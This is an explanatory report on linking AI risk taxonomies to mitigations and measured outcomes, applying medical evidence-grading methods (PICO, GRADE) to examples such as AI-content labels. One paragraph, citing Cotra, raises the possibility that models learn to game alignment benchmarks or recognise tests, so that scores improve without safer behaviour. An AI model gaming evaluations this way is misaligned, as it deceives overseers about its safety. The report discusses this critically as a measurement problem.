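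Maintainers still have to choose how many concepts to use, and the choice affects how many matches they find. The MIT classification has 24 subdomains, Galdon Clavell and colleagues use 70 subcategories, and the AIR 2024 taxonomy has 314 risk types. *Whose Risks Count?* checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk behind each incident. With the 24 subdomains, 50% of incidents had no match before or after the event. The figure fell to 42% with the seven broad domains, and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. Two coders also checked 94 incidents that did have matches and confirmed 89 of them. This is a useful test of whether links are right, but it doesn't show how many were missed.

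### Mappings and ontologies

A mapping shows how the concepts in one list correspond to those in another. Mapping each of the 74 MIT source documents to every other would take 2,701 mappings, while mapping each to a shared list would take 74. IBM's AI Risk Atlas could serve as that list. It arranges risks by where they arise: training data, use of the model, its output, non-technical causes and AI agents. IBM's open-source toolkit, Risk Atlas Nexus, connects the Atlas to other taxonomies, including the one by Galdon Clavell and colleagues. The Atlas suits developers, who can look up the risks at the stage they are working on. Galdon Clavell and colleagues object that regulators mostly organise risks by type of harm, which makes the Atlas harder to use for checking compliance.

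Their own taxonomy maps to 18 frameworks, using five kinds of link from SKOS, a web standard for vocabularies: exact, close, broad, narrow and related. They rarely use "exact". For example, they list ten links to eight frameworks for unequal outcomes between protected groups, and none is exact. This is partly because some frameworks list harms and others list activities, such as doing an impact assessment, and a harm can't be the same thing as an activity.

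They also leave a risk unmatched when nothing fits well. When they compared their taxonomy with the 12 risk areas in NIST's guidance on generative AI, they found seven direct matches, four partial ones and no adequate match for intellectual property. An MIT entry on copyright would therefore have to stay unlinked or get a new concept. Either is better than a forced match, which would inflate the count for another risk.

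A link can become wrong when the concept it points to changes. Galdon Clavell and colleagues later broadened the concept of PII leakage to include confidential business information and renamed the concept. The old identifier redirects to the new one, so citations still work, but an entry that matched the old concept exactly may now be narrower than the new one. Each link should record the version of the concept, and maintainers should recheck the links whenever a definition changes.

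Mapped frameworks that agree on a risk may also draw on one another. The leak of personal data, for example, maps to seven frameworks, including the MIT repository. Three of the others (IBM's Atlas, NIST's guidance and AIR 2024) appear to be among the repository's sources, so their agreement with it isn't independent support.

Unlike a mapping, an ontology also defines kinds of things and the relations between them, such as a system, its purpose, the people it affects and the risks it creates. With such records, software could find every risk of leaked data that affects job applicants. Golpayegani and colleagues note that the MIT taxonomy is available as a spreadsheet but lacks this machine-readable structure. They merged their own ontologies into the Data Privacy Vocabulary, a shared resource that a community group maintains, so the ontologies should depend less on a single research team.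 But their project spanned seven successive versions of the EU's AI Act, and many of the MIT repository's sources give too little detail to fill in such records.

For the MIT repository, a table of shared concepts and links is the better first step. The team could start with the privacy subdomain, which has roughly 75 entries, or about 2,800 pairs. Two people could link those entries independently and publish their disagreements along with the links. The team could then replace the invented match rate of one in 1,000 with a measured one, and realistically estimate how long the rest of the repository would take.

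## Connecting each mitigation to a risk and a measured outcome

A table of shared concepts could show the civil servant that three rows describe one privacy leak, but she would still need to know what her department can do about the leak and whether it would work. Many mitigation databases list actions beside risks. A listing alone doesn't show that an action works, because maintainers pair actions with risks for several reasons, and evidence that the action helps is only one of them.

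### Assigned, intended and measured links

Suppose a database lists "remove personal data from the training text" under privacy leaks. A coder may have put it there because the two seemed to belong together, or the framework's authors may have proposed it for that purpose. Or researchers may have trained one model on the cleaned text and another on the original, then counted how often each leaked personal data. The table gives each kind of link a short name.

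| Link | What it records | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned | A coder or program matched the mitigation to the risk | A second coder picks a different risk |
| Intended | The framework's authors proposed the mitigation for that risk | The framework names another risk, or none |
| Measured | A study compared results with and without the mitigation | A better study finds a different effect |

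Coders can agree completely on which risk to link a mitigation to, even if the mitigation is useless. The links they assign can also differ for no good reason. For example, PromptRiskDB lists more defences for one row than for another, although both describe the same privacy leak.

A measured link between a mitigation and a risk has a direction and a size. A study may find that a mitigation has no effect, or that it reduces one risk and increases another. For example, a filter that blocks questions about overdoses might also block a nurse who needs the answer for work. A database with a single "addresses this risk" column can't record these results. Maintainers could instead record the type of each link, who made it and the page it came from. For measured links, they could also record the estimated effect and its margin of error.

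### Turning an entry into a question

A typical entry is "Conduct red teaming", which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. Because frameworks use the term for different actions by different people, two studies of "red teaming" could reach opposite results and both be right.

The PICO question format that medical reviewers use (population, intervention, comparison and outcome) avoids this. For an AI mitigation, it helps to add who acts and over what period. Here is the entry rewritten for the chatbot the civil servant's department wants to buy.

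| Element | Rewritten entry |
|---|---|
| Population | A chatbot that answers the public's questions about benefits, and the people who use it |
| Actor | Five outside testers, and the supplier |
| Intervention | The testers attack the chatbot for two weeks, and the supplier fixes the faults they find |
| Comparison | The supplier's usual tests alone |
| Outcome | Conversations per million in which the chatbot reveals someone else's personal data |
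| Time | The first six months after launch |

A mitigation's apparent effect can depend on what it is compared with, which is easy to forget. Red teaming will probably look much more effective when compared with no testing than with a supplier's usual tests, which may already catch most of the same faults.

The intervention includes the repairs because finding a fault doesn't remove it. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 report from the AI governance research centre GovAI, likewise describes evaluations before release as informing decisions about release conditions and safeguard design. If the supplier ignored the testers, a study would show no benefit, and readers might wrongly conclude that the testers had found nothing useful.

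Questions this narrow could turn one vague entry into dozens of precise ones, because an answer for a benefits chatbot may not hold for an AI agent that writes software. Reviewers can combine some of these entries later if the results look similar, which is easier than separating results that someone has already merged.

The format also works for policies. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, which examined a UK rule requiring listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Those companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. The study has a population (UK listed companies), an intervention (the disclosure rule), a comparison (the European peers) and an outcome (emissions). Researchers could study a rule on disclosing AI risks in the same way if some countries adopted one before others. They would first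 need a measure of harm that companies could report as consistently as tonnes of carbon dioxide, and most AI risks have no such measure.

### What the MIT database links

For its 2025 database, the MIT group classified 13 source documents by whether they connect mitigations to risks. Seven do so explicitly. One, the Unified Control Framework, pairs an "AI alignment validation system" with the risk of an AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. Two do so only implicitly, through the wording of a mitigation such as "Model Evaluation of Dangerous Capabilities". The other four make no connection.

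The documents vary greatly in length. The seven explicit ones supplied 539 of the 831 mitigations, the two implicit ones 221, and the remaining four 71. The intended risk may therefore already be stated in the source documents for nearly two thirds of the database. But *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* describes fields for an identifier, a name and a description, and none for the risk. The team could recover many intended links by going back to the seven explicit documents, although some of their mitigations may have no stated risk.

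*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* tried sorting mitigations by the risk they address. It instead grouped them by the stage of an AI system's life and by whether an action targets the technology or people's behaviour, because more of the mitigations fit that structure. That was a reasonable choice for a first taxonomy, and the paper calls connecting mitigations to risks a critical next step. For now, someone worried about privacy leaks has to look through categories such as "data governance" and "testing and auditing" and judge which entries might help.

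The database's definition of a mitigation could mislead such a reader into thinking that every entry works. It defines a mitigation as something that makes a risk less likely or less harmful, and the team extracted only items that met this definition. But the team did not evaluate effectiveness, cost or interactions between mitigations, so in practice it must have accepted actions that were meant to reduce a risk. *The AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's web page for the database, also describes the database as linking each mitigation to "supporting evidence". This probably means the passage in the source document, not a study of the mitigation's effect.

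Interactions matter because organisations rarely use one mitigation alone. Suppose two filters each stop 80% of harmful requests. If they fail independently, the share that gets past both is

(1 − 0.8) × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04, or 4%

If two filters each miss 20% of the requests they should block, 4% get through both when their misses are independent, but 20% get through when they miss the same requests. A study of either filter alone couldn't tell these cases apart, so the repository should link some measured outcomes to a combination of mitigations.

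*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* describes plans to conduct a systematic review of mitigation frameworks, drawing on academic papers, other reports and expert consultation, and then revise the taxonomy. The review would be a good opportunity to add fields for the risk and for who should act. Users could then filter by both, though the database would still lack a comparison and a measured outcome.

A field for the risk would also need a note on whether each answer came from the framework or from a coder, so that users can filter out the coder's guesses. If a framework named the risk, the field would record an intended link. Four of the 13 frameworks so far named none, so a coder would have to supply the risk for those.

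### What experts expect to work

In the absence of measurements, researchers have asked experts. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, surveyed 76 specialists in AI safety and in areas such as critical infrastructure, democratic processes and weapons. The experts rated 27 measures that providers of large general-purpose models could take. For each measure, they said how far they agreed that it would effectively reduce four risks:

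- disruption of critical sectors
- harm to democratic processes
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- bias and discrimination

The table gives the lowest and highest agreement across the four risks for five of the measures.

| Measure | Lowest agreement | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information | 70% | 91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70% | 86% |
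| Third-party audits before release | 62% | 87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51% | 84% |
| Protections for whistleblowers | 66% | 75% |

Experts' agreement on filtering varies by 33 percentage points depending on the risk, while their agreement on whistleblower protections varies by only nine. This is a good reason to record a separate link for each risk. An average would make the two measures look similar and hide that the experts evidently thought filtering much more useful against some risks than others.

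The percentages count how many experts agreed that a measure helps, and all of them could agree while expecting only a small effect. The order of the measures is also uncertain, because a result of 70% would have a margin of error of about ten points even if the 76 experts had been a random sample and all of them had answered. Only about six of them worked in industry, where people are most likely to know how a measure works in practice.

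Uuk and colleagues chose the measures partly because they could plausibly reduce risk and because experts had recommended them before. They also refined an earlier list of 37 measures after workshop attendees rated it, so high agreement was likely from the start. More importantly, they assumed that each measure would be legally required, well executed and overseen by competent regulators. A voluntary audit by a firm that wants repeat business could do much worse than the survey suggests. The survey is still useful for deciding what to study first, and Uuk and colleagues call for empirical evidence on effectiveness.

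The survey is also one of the 13 sources of the 2025 MIT database, which took 28 mitigations from it. The database has fields only for an identifier, a name and a description, so it has no obvious place for the ratings. A measure that up to 91% of experts endorsed therefore looks the same as one from a bill that came with no assessment.

Saeri and colleagues describe a later companion Delphi study, in which 272 experts judged 24 AI risks over three rounds. The experts estimated the severity of harm up to 2030 if organisations add no AI-specific mitigations, and again if organisations and governments make "pragmatic, cost-effective efforts". The second scenario provides the comparison that Uuk's survey left implicit. But it covers a whole package of efforts, so readers can't tell how much the experts credited to audits, filters or any other single measure.

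GovAI reviews the empirical evidence for only five safeguards against extreme misuse: filtering the training data, further training to change a model's behaviour, monitoring, access control, and evaluations before release. The report also covers each safeguard's limitations and current practice among leading developers. A maintainer who wants to connect mitigations to measured outcomes would do better to start with these five than with all 831 entries in the MIT database.

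### What organisations do after an incident

Incident databases are another possible source of evidence, since they can record what people did when something went wrong. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to extract the reported responses for 9,705 entries in three incident databases, using one news article per entry. The model found no reported response in 2,803 of them. It then classified 6,893 entries using categories that extend the 2025 MIT taxonomy, and the most common label was an investigation of the incident.

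In each database, 77% to 81% of the classified entries included at least one type of response with no category of its own in the MIT taxonomy, such as lawsuits, fines, compensation or the withdrawal of a feature. Courts, police or regulators were involved in 34% to 45% of entries. The MIT taxonomy came from documents about what organisations should plan to do, so it has few categories for what others do to them afterwards.

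News coverage probably accounts for part of this difference. Lawsuits are public and newsworthy, while a company may retrain a model without telling anyone outside. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge this bias and note that some of their additions subdivide existing MIT categories. They also did not remove incidents that appear in more than one database. The figures are therefore better evidence of which responses reach the news than of how organisations usually respond.

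One of the added categories, denial, accounts for about 1% of labels. A denial is not a mitigation under the MIT definition because it does not reduce risk. It still belongs in an incident record, since a company that denies a fault may take longer to fix it.

Some entries describe a response in detail. After a 2023 data breach exposed ChatGPT users' conversations and payment information, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked the service in Italy, fixed several of the violations the authority had identified, and resumed service that spring. The entry records who acted, what they did, where and when, but it can't be used to measure whether the response reduced leaks because it lacks the number of leaks before and after, and the number in a country that took no action.

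Popchanovska and colleagues state that their data show what the news reported, and that a reported response may have been only a promise. The extraction can make it even harder to tell promises from actions. When a second language model compared 375 extracted statements with the original articles, it judged 87% faithful. Most of the others had lost a hedge or an attribution. Such an error could turn "the company said it would hire more moderators" into "the company hired more moderators".

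Even perfect extraction would leave selection bias, because an incident database contains cases in which prevention failed or was never tried. If a red team finds a leak and the supplier fixes it before launch, the database has no entry for it. Researchers who want to know whether red teaming prevents leaks also need to count the systems that had no incident, both with and without red teaming.

### What companies disclose

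Companies know which mitigations they use, so their documents could in principle fill this gap. Saeri and colleagues examined public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and found that 71 of the companies reported at least one mitigation. They planned to link each mitigation to the risk it addressed, but dropped the plan because companies rarely gave enough detail.

Only 68 of the 100 companies acknowledged any specific AI risk, so at least three must have reported a mitigation without acknowledging any risk. A company might, for example, announce an AI ethics committee without saying what it is supposed to prevent.

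Acknowledgement of a risk had no clear relationship with how severe experts in the Delphi study considered it (correlation −0.16, interval −0.54 to 0.28). Among the 13 companies that develop general-purpose models, 11 acknowledged discrimination and two acknowledged misalignment, the risk of AI systems acting against human goals. The study covered only listed companies, so it excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. Silence about a risk is also weak evidence of neglect, because a company may manage the risk well without mentioning it.

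Better reporting forms would help. The Hiroshima AI Process, backed by the G7 countries, runs a voluntary framework in which organisations describe how they manage AI risks. Munkhbayar, Nadgir and colleagues (2026) found that companies benefited internally and externally from the first round of reports. But Saeri and colleagues cite reviewers who found the 24 reports too general and hard to compare. A second version, released in May 2026, has more structured questions, with separate ones for developers, application providers and deployers. It still has no questions about which risks an organisation faces or which mitigation addresses which risk.

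Asking every reporting organisation one extra question would be enough to learn which risk each mitigation is meant to address. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already requires organisations to list every control and justify including or excluding it. Organisations could name the risk in that justification. Outsiders would then know what each control was for, though they would still have to trust that it worked.

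### Drawing an evidence gap map

An evidence gap map is a grid that shows which questions researchers have studied. Each row is an intervention, each column is an outcome, and each cell lists the studies that measured that outcome for that intervention. The map below is an invented example in which a search for studies on preventing privacy leaks found nine, each of which measured one outcome.

| Mitigation | Leaks in a laboratory test | Leaks in real use | People harmed by leaks |
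|---|---|---|---|
| Removing personal data from training text | 4 studies | None found | None found |
| Filtering the model's output | 3 studies | 1 study | None found |
| Red teaming, followed by repairs | 1 study | None found | None found |

Someone choosing a research project would see that the right-hand column is empty. Choosing a mitigation takes more care, because the map shows only where evidence exists. Removing personal data has the most laboratory studies, but all four might have found that it makes no difference. Readers have to open the studies to see what they found, and rating how far to trust the findings is a separate step.

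Maintainers should mark a cell "none found" only after someone has searched for evidence, and use separate marks for cells that nobody has searched for and combinations that make no sense. They should also show the date of the search, as in the rest of the repository. Otherwise an empty cell may reflect an old search, and researchers may repeat work that others have since finished.

Entries based on expert opinion also need their own mark. In the Uuk survey, experts rated 27 measures against four risks, so the survey could add entries to 108 cells of a map without measuring an effect for any of them. A funder glancing at that map might think the subject was well covered.

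A table matching the 23 subcategories in the 2025 MIT mitigation taxonomy to the 24 risk subdomains would have 552 cells, and more if each risk were divided into separate outcomes. Filling it would also require a new literature search. The MIT risk repository excludes documents about a single risk, and the mitigation scan looked only for frameworks, so both searches left out the papers most likely to report an experiment. A pilot on privacy leaks would show how much work the full table would take.

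### When a proxy stands in for harm

The left-hand column of such a map is likely to fill first, because counting harm is harder than running laboratory tests. Suppose a chatbot reveals someone's data in one conversation in 10,000, and a mitigation halves that rate. Researchers would need to check for leaks in about 470,000 conversations with the mitigation and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The effect of red teaming is even harder to measure, because a red team tests a chatbot once, not each conversation. Comparing a chatbot that was red-teamed with one that wasn't therefore gives only one case on each side, however many people use them.

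Researchers often measure a proxy for a harm, something easier to observe that they expect to change along with it. But a proxy can improve while the harm gets worse. Doctors once gave some heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are associated with sudden death. The drugs did suppress them, but a large trial found that patients taking the drugs were more likely to die than those who weren't.

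For AI, benchmark scores are the most common proxy for harm. Galdon Clavell and colleagues praise AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark built on the AIR 2024 risk taxonomy, for taking the unusual step of measuring risks as well as listing them. To measure a mitigation's effect, researchers would have to run such a benchmark on the same model with and without the mitigation. Even then, a better score may not mean safer behaviour. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training only taught the models to game them. A mitigation that raises the score by making a model recognise the test would have a measured link to the benchmark but no effect on harm.

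The number of companies with an AI policy is a reasonable measure of adoption but a poor measure of safety, because a company can adopt a policy and not follow it. Saeri and colleagues cite research on environmental and social reporting in which companies used disclosure as a substitute for changing their practices.

For some proxies, it isn't clear whether a higher number is better. A red team that reports 40 faults may be more skilled than one that reports five, or it may have tested a worse system. Incident reporting, the measure with the highest peak agreement in the Uuk survey, has the same problem. If a new reporting rule works, the number of recorded incidents should rise at first, so a database that used incident counts as the outcome would list the rule as harmful.

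Maintainers can keep proxies, since many mitigations may have no other measured outcome for years. They can label each outcome as a policy adopted, a practice carried out, a test result or a harm observed, and let users filter by the label. They can also look for a proxy closer to the mitigation's purpose. For incident reporting, that might be the time between the first report of a fault and its repair, or the number of other companies that fix the same fault before it hurts anyone.

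## Rating the certainty of evidence with GRADE

A measured link shows that someone has tested a mitigation, but not how much to trust the result. Medical reviewers usually rate the certainty of evidence with GRADE, which more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. Cochrane reviewers follow *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024). In 2025 a group led by Gordon Guyatt, one of GRADE's developers, published a simpler version, Core GRADE, in seven *BMJ* articles.

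### What a rating applies to

Reviewers rate all the studies of one question and one outcome together rather than rating each paper, so one review can contain several ratings. Schünemann and colleagues give the example of a review of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots has a high rating, but the evidence that they reduce swelling has a low one, partly because nobody had validated the way the trials measured swelling.

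A mitigation such as "label AI-generated content" needs a separate grade for each outcome. Labels may change what people believe without changing what they share, and the evidence may be better for one outcome than for the other.

Reviewers also have to choose a threshold for rating certainty. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers two options, which are zero, for reviewers who ask whether a treatment has any effect, and the smallest difference that patients would consider important. The rating expresses how confident reviewers are that the true effect lies on the stated side of the threshold. The table adapts the paper's standard wording to a mitigation that appears to have an important benefit.

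| Certainty | What reviewers write |
|---|---|
| High | The mitigation has an important benefit |
| Moderate | The mitigation likely has an important benefit |
| Low | The mitigation may have an important benefit |
| Very low | We are very uncertain whether the mitigation has an important benefit |

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Evidence from other studies of an intervention starts at low, because the groups may have differed from the beginning. For example, a company that installs a privacy filter may already be more careful than one that doesn't. Some reviewers use a tool called ROBINS-I, which assesses this problem directly, and start all evidence at high. They then nearly always lower evidence from non-randomised studies by two levels, which brings it back to low.

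Many AI studies are neither randomized trials nor observational studies. For example, a researcher can run the same prompts through the same model with and without a filter, so that only the filter differs. It seems reasonable to start such a test at high certainty and assess its artificial setting separately.

### Five reasons to rate down

Reviewers then consider five possible problems. A serious problem usually lowers the rating by one level and a very serious one by two, but no rating can fall below "very low".

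Risk of bias concerns flaws in how researchers designed or ran the studies. Someone who grades chatbot transcripts knowing which came from the filtered model may grade that model more leniently. In *Core GRADE 4*, Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask reviewers to class each study as having a low or high risk of bias and see how much weight each group carries. If the high-risk studies dominate, reviewers usually rate down the certainty of the evidence. If there is enough low-risk evidence and its results differ, they use only that evidence. In a review of steroids for pneumonia, the high-risk trials suggested that patients left hospital 4.4 days sooner, and the low-risk trials suggested one day. The reviewers used the one-day figure and did not rate down for risk of bias.

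Inconsistency means that studies have clearly different results and nobody can explain why. Suppose red teaming followed by repairs halved privacy leaks in two studies and made no difference in two others. A department considering red teaming wouldn't know which result to expect. *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, Schandelmaier and colleagues, 2025) advises reviewers to write down a few possible explanations in advance, ideally no more than three, and to predict how each would affect the results. They might predict that red teaming helps more when a chatbot can search internal files. If the data support this explanation, reviewers report results separately for chatbots that can search internal files and those that can't. Reviewers don't rate down a single study for inconsistency, because there are no other results to compare it with. A mitigation with one study can therefore get a better rating than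 one with four, because nobody has tried to repeat the result.

Evidence is indirect when the people, intervention, comparison or outcome in the studies differ from those in the question. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) worry most about proxies for the outcome that matters. They might lower the certainty rating by one level for a fairly good proxy, such as bone density for fractures, and by two for a remote one, such as calcium levels in the blood. Evidence from a benchmark score that stands in for leaks in real use would lose at least one level.

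Imprecision is the easiest of the five to calculate. Suppose researchers randomly show 1,000 people a false post, with a label for half of them. In the labelled group 30% believe the claim, compared with 36% in the other group. The 95% interval for the difference is

(p₂ − p₁) ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n₂) = 6 ± 5.8 points

The interval runs from 0.2 to about 12 points. Because it excludes zero, a reviewer who asks whether labels have any effect wouldn't rate the evidence down. A reviewer who has decided that a reduction of less than 3 points is too small to matter would rate it down one level, because the interval extends below 3. With the same percentages, the researchers would need about 1,880 people in each group to get the whole interval above 3 points.

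With only 50 people in each group, the interval would run from 12 points more belief to 24 points less. That range includes both an important harm and an important benefit, which usually lowers the certainty rating by two levels. Guyatt and colleagues also distrust very large effects from small samples, even if the interval crosses no threshold, because later studies often fail to repeat them. This rule would apply to a filter that cut leaks from 12 to two in 100 test conversations.

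Publication bias arises when researchers or sponsors hold back results they don't like. Guyatt and colleagues cite a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a form that made them look positive. An AI company could likewise test ten filters and publish only the two that worked. Outsiders would have trouble discovering the other eight, because there is no comparable register of companies' internal AI tests. Reviewers can still suspect publication bias when all the studies are small and come from firms that sell the product.

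### Reasons to rate up

Observational evidence can also gain levels of certainty. In Core GRADE, if a study has no other serious flaws, reviewers consider adding one level when an intervention at least halves or doubles the risk, and two when it changes the risk fivefold. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had about 4.5 times the odds of sudden infant death, which is enough for one extra level.

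Suppose that government offices with an output filter have a sixth as many leaks as offices without one. GRADE's rule for large effects could raise the certainty of this evidence from low to high, because a hidden difference between the groups could rarely produce such a large effect. But the rule is based on modelling from medicine and may be too generous for AI. An office that installs a filter probably also trains its staff and limits which files the chatbot can open, so the combined difference between the groups could be large.

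A dose-response gradient is another reason to rate up. For example, leaks might fall step by step as offices chose stricter filter settings. A gradient can also be misleading. People who drank more coffee once appeared to have more pancreatic cancer, but the cause was smoking, and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

Schünemann and colleagues also let reviewers rate up if the likely biases would have hidden the effect, a third reason that Core GRADE leaves out. This would apply if a company put filters only on its most leak-prone chatbots and those chatbots still leaked less than the rest.

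In one exception that is especially useful for AI, Guyatt and colleagues accept a well-run study without a comparison group as high-certainty evidence of a harm that almost never happens without the intervention. For example, a database of 97,000 colonoscopies gives a reliable rate of bowel perforation, because bowels rarely perforate by themselves. Questions wrongly blocked by a chatbot's filter are a similar harm, because they can't occur without the filter. A company could estimate how often its filter stops a legitimate question without running a trial, by having people check a random sample of what it blocked and comparing the result with total use.

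### Do labels reduce belief in false content?

Labels on AI-generated content are a good mitigation to practise grading on, because researchers have tested them in randomised experiments. The question is whether people are less likely to believe false AI-generated content when it is labelled as AI-generated than when it has no label.

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading. Each participant saw one post and, after an unrelated task, rated how much they believed its claim. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), all participants saw the same 24 posts. These combined true and false claims with AI and human-made images, so the experiment could also detect side effects. Lin and Zhang (2026)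 ran an experiment with text posts about science.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of an AI label on belief in false content |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | 3,223 in the US | 0.14 standard deviations lower (interval 0.03 to 0.24) |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | 4,356 in the US | 0.18 standard deviations lower (interval 0.11 to 0.25) |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 in the US and EU | 15.1% believed the claim with a label, 17.9% without |
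| Lin and Zhang | 433 | Credibility of false posts rose |

The figure for December 2023 is an average across posts with and without an extra warning that the image could mislead people. To compare the first three rows, suppose that belief follows a bell curve and that 17.9% of people believe a claim without a label. A shift of 0.14 standard deviations would reduce that to about 14.5%, and a shift of 0.18 to about 13.6%. In all three experiments with images, labels therefore appear to reduce belief by roughly 3 or 4 percentage points.

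Several other experiments on labels measured different outcomes. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that a label made a news article seem less accurate to a representative sample of 3,861 people in the UK, but did not change their support for a policy. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that a label made no significant difference to how well AI-written arguments persuaded 1,601 Americans on policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An argument can be persuasive without being false, so these results belong in other rows of the repository.

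### Rating the evidence on labels

All four experiments are randomised, so the evidence starts at high.

Risk of bias is a close call, but it doesn't seem serious enough to lower the certainty rating by a level. Participants could see the labels, and some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told participants that the task was to identify false claims, but they gave the unlabelled group the same instructions. Wittenberg and colleagues put another task between the label and the question about belief. The three larger experiments were also preregistered, which limits the scope for choosing a convenient analysis.

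The results are inconsistent, which lowers the rating by one level. Labels reduced belief in three experiments and increased it in the fourth. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Li and Yang, who found that labels had no significant effect on the perceived accuracy of accurate and inaccurate articles. In *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images did not affect whether people thought the images were true. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 24 publications on AI misinformation found that labels reduce credibility modestly on average, but that the effect varies widely.

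The explanation that labels work on images and fail on text was formed after seeing the results, and the experiment on political images doesn't fit it. The wording of the labels may also matter. The Debrief reports that Lin and Zhang's label read "the content was detected as being generated by AI", which some people may have taken as a sign that someone had checked the post. A new experiment could test both explanations by putting the same labels on images and text.

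Whether to rate down for imprecision depends on the threshold. Both of Wittenberg and colleagues' intervals exclude zero, so there is no reason to rate down if the question is whether labels reduce belief at all. With a 3-point threshold, there is a reason to rate down, because the October interval corresponds to a reduction of about 1 to 6 points and Höltervennhoff and colleagues' estimate is 2.8 points, just below the threshold.

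There is little sign of publication bias, since null and unwelcome results have been published. Two of Wittenberg's co-authors had received research funding from Google, and one of them had also received funding from Meta. Wittenberg later took a job at Meta. These connections are worth recording, but the experiments were large and preregistered, and it isn't obvious which result the companies would have preferred.

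### From surveys to real platforms

The rating drops another level for indirectness, mainly because reading a post in a survey is so different from scrolling past it. Participants saw one post and had to say whether its claim was true. Wittenberg and colleagues always showed the label to people in the labelled groups. But real platforms mostly rely on users to declare AI use, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues explain, and a screenshot removes the hidden data that could identify an image automatically. Users may also have a reason not to declare it. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which labelled content got less engagement.

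Suppose that half of false AI posts carry a label and half of the people who see a labelled post notice the label. If the label has no effect on anyone else, a reduction of 2.8 points shrinks to 2.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7 points across all viewers. Both proportions are hypothetical, but researchers could measure the real ones.

Whether evidence counts as indirect depends on the decision it informs. Guyatt and colleagues describe a trial in which researchers invited some people to have a colonoscopy and did not invite others. The invitations reduced colorectal cancer by 18%, although many of the people invited never came. For Norway, researchers estimated a 45% reduction among people who had the test. A patient deciding whether to go needs the 45% figure, while a health ministry planning a screening programme needs the 18% figure. Similarly, a person who wants to know whether to pay attention to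 labels can use the survey experiments fairly directly. A regulator considering a labelling law needs to know what happens when many labels are missing, so the experiments deserve a lower rating for that purpose.

Labels may also change how people judge unlabelled content. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people shown labels were more likely than those shown none to believe false claims with human-made images, perhaps because the missing label reassured them. They were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images, and were slightly worse overall at telling true claims from false ones. *It Works When It Works* found limited evidence that labelled images make later unlabelled AI images seem more authentic, but a rise in general suspicion cancelled this out.

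### From older AI systems to current ones

The images in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and at least one came from version 4 of the image generator Midjourney. Current images are more convincing. People may therefore depend more on labels now, or they may have become so suspicious of images that a label adds little. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, scepticism towards visual misinformation has grown, while recent studies find AI-written text more credible than earlier studies did. Nobody can work out the net effect from the old experiments alone.

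Medical reviewers have faced the same difficulty with viruses. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibodies reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Omicron variants then replaced the earlier ones, and the antibodies neutralised omicron much less well in laboratory tests. Without new trials, the organisation's panel decided that the old trials were now very indirect evidence and recommended strongly against the antibodies.

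AI researchers can often check quickly whether an old result still holds. They could repeat a survey experiment with current images in a few weeks, or run an old test of a filter on a new model in a day. If the result holds, the maintainer has a good reason not to rate the evidence down for age. Until someone has checked, the entry should name the systems in each study so that users can see how old they are.

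Guyatt and colleagues report that guideline writers on diabetes devices, which change quickly as AI does, have alternated between excluding studies of obsolete devices and including them with a lower rating. Including older studies with a lower rating is better for most AI mitigations, because excluding them would leave very little evidence. For the evidence on labels, lowering the rating by one level for indirectness is enough to account for both the survey setting and the age of the images, though another rater might lower it by two.

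### The summary-of-findings table

The evidence that labels reduce belief in false content starts at high certainty and drops to low, losing one level for inconsistency and one for indirectness. The evidence that they reduce it by at least 3 points loses another level for imprecision and ends at very low. In GRADE's wording, labels may reduce belief in false AI content, but we are very uncertain whether the reduction is large enough to matter.

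Reviewers present such results in a summary-of-findings table, with one row for each outcome. This is the row for the first question.

| Outcome | Without label | With label | Participants | Certainty | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who believe a false claim in AI-generated content, asked during the survey | 18 in 100 | About 15 in 100 (images only) | 9,366 in four experiments | Low | Results conflict; survey setting and older AI images |

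The percentages come from the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the only one of the four with a simple count of believers. The participant total includes people who saw other kinds of label. A proper review would pool the results and give an interval. It would also search for more experiments, such as the one in *No easy fix to countering AI generated visual disinformation*, in which Weikmann, Tulin and colleagues compared AI labels with fact-check labels and community notes among 1,018 people in the Netherlands.

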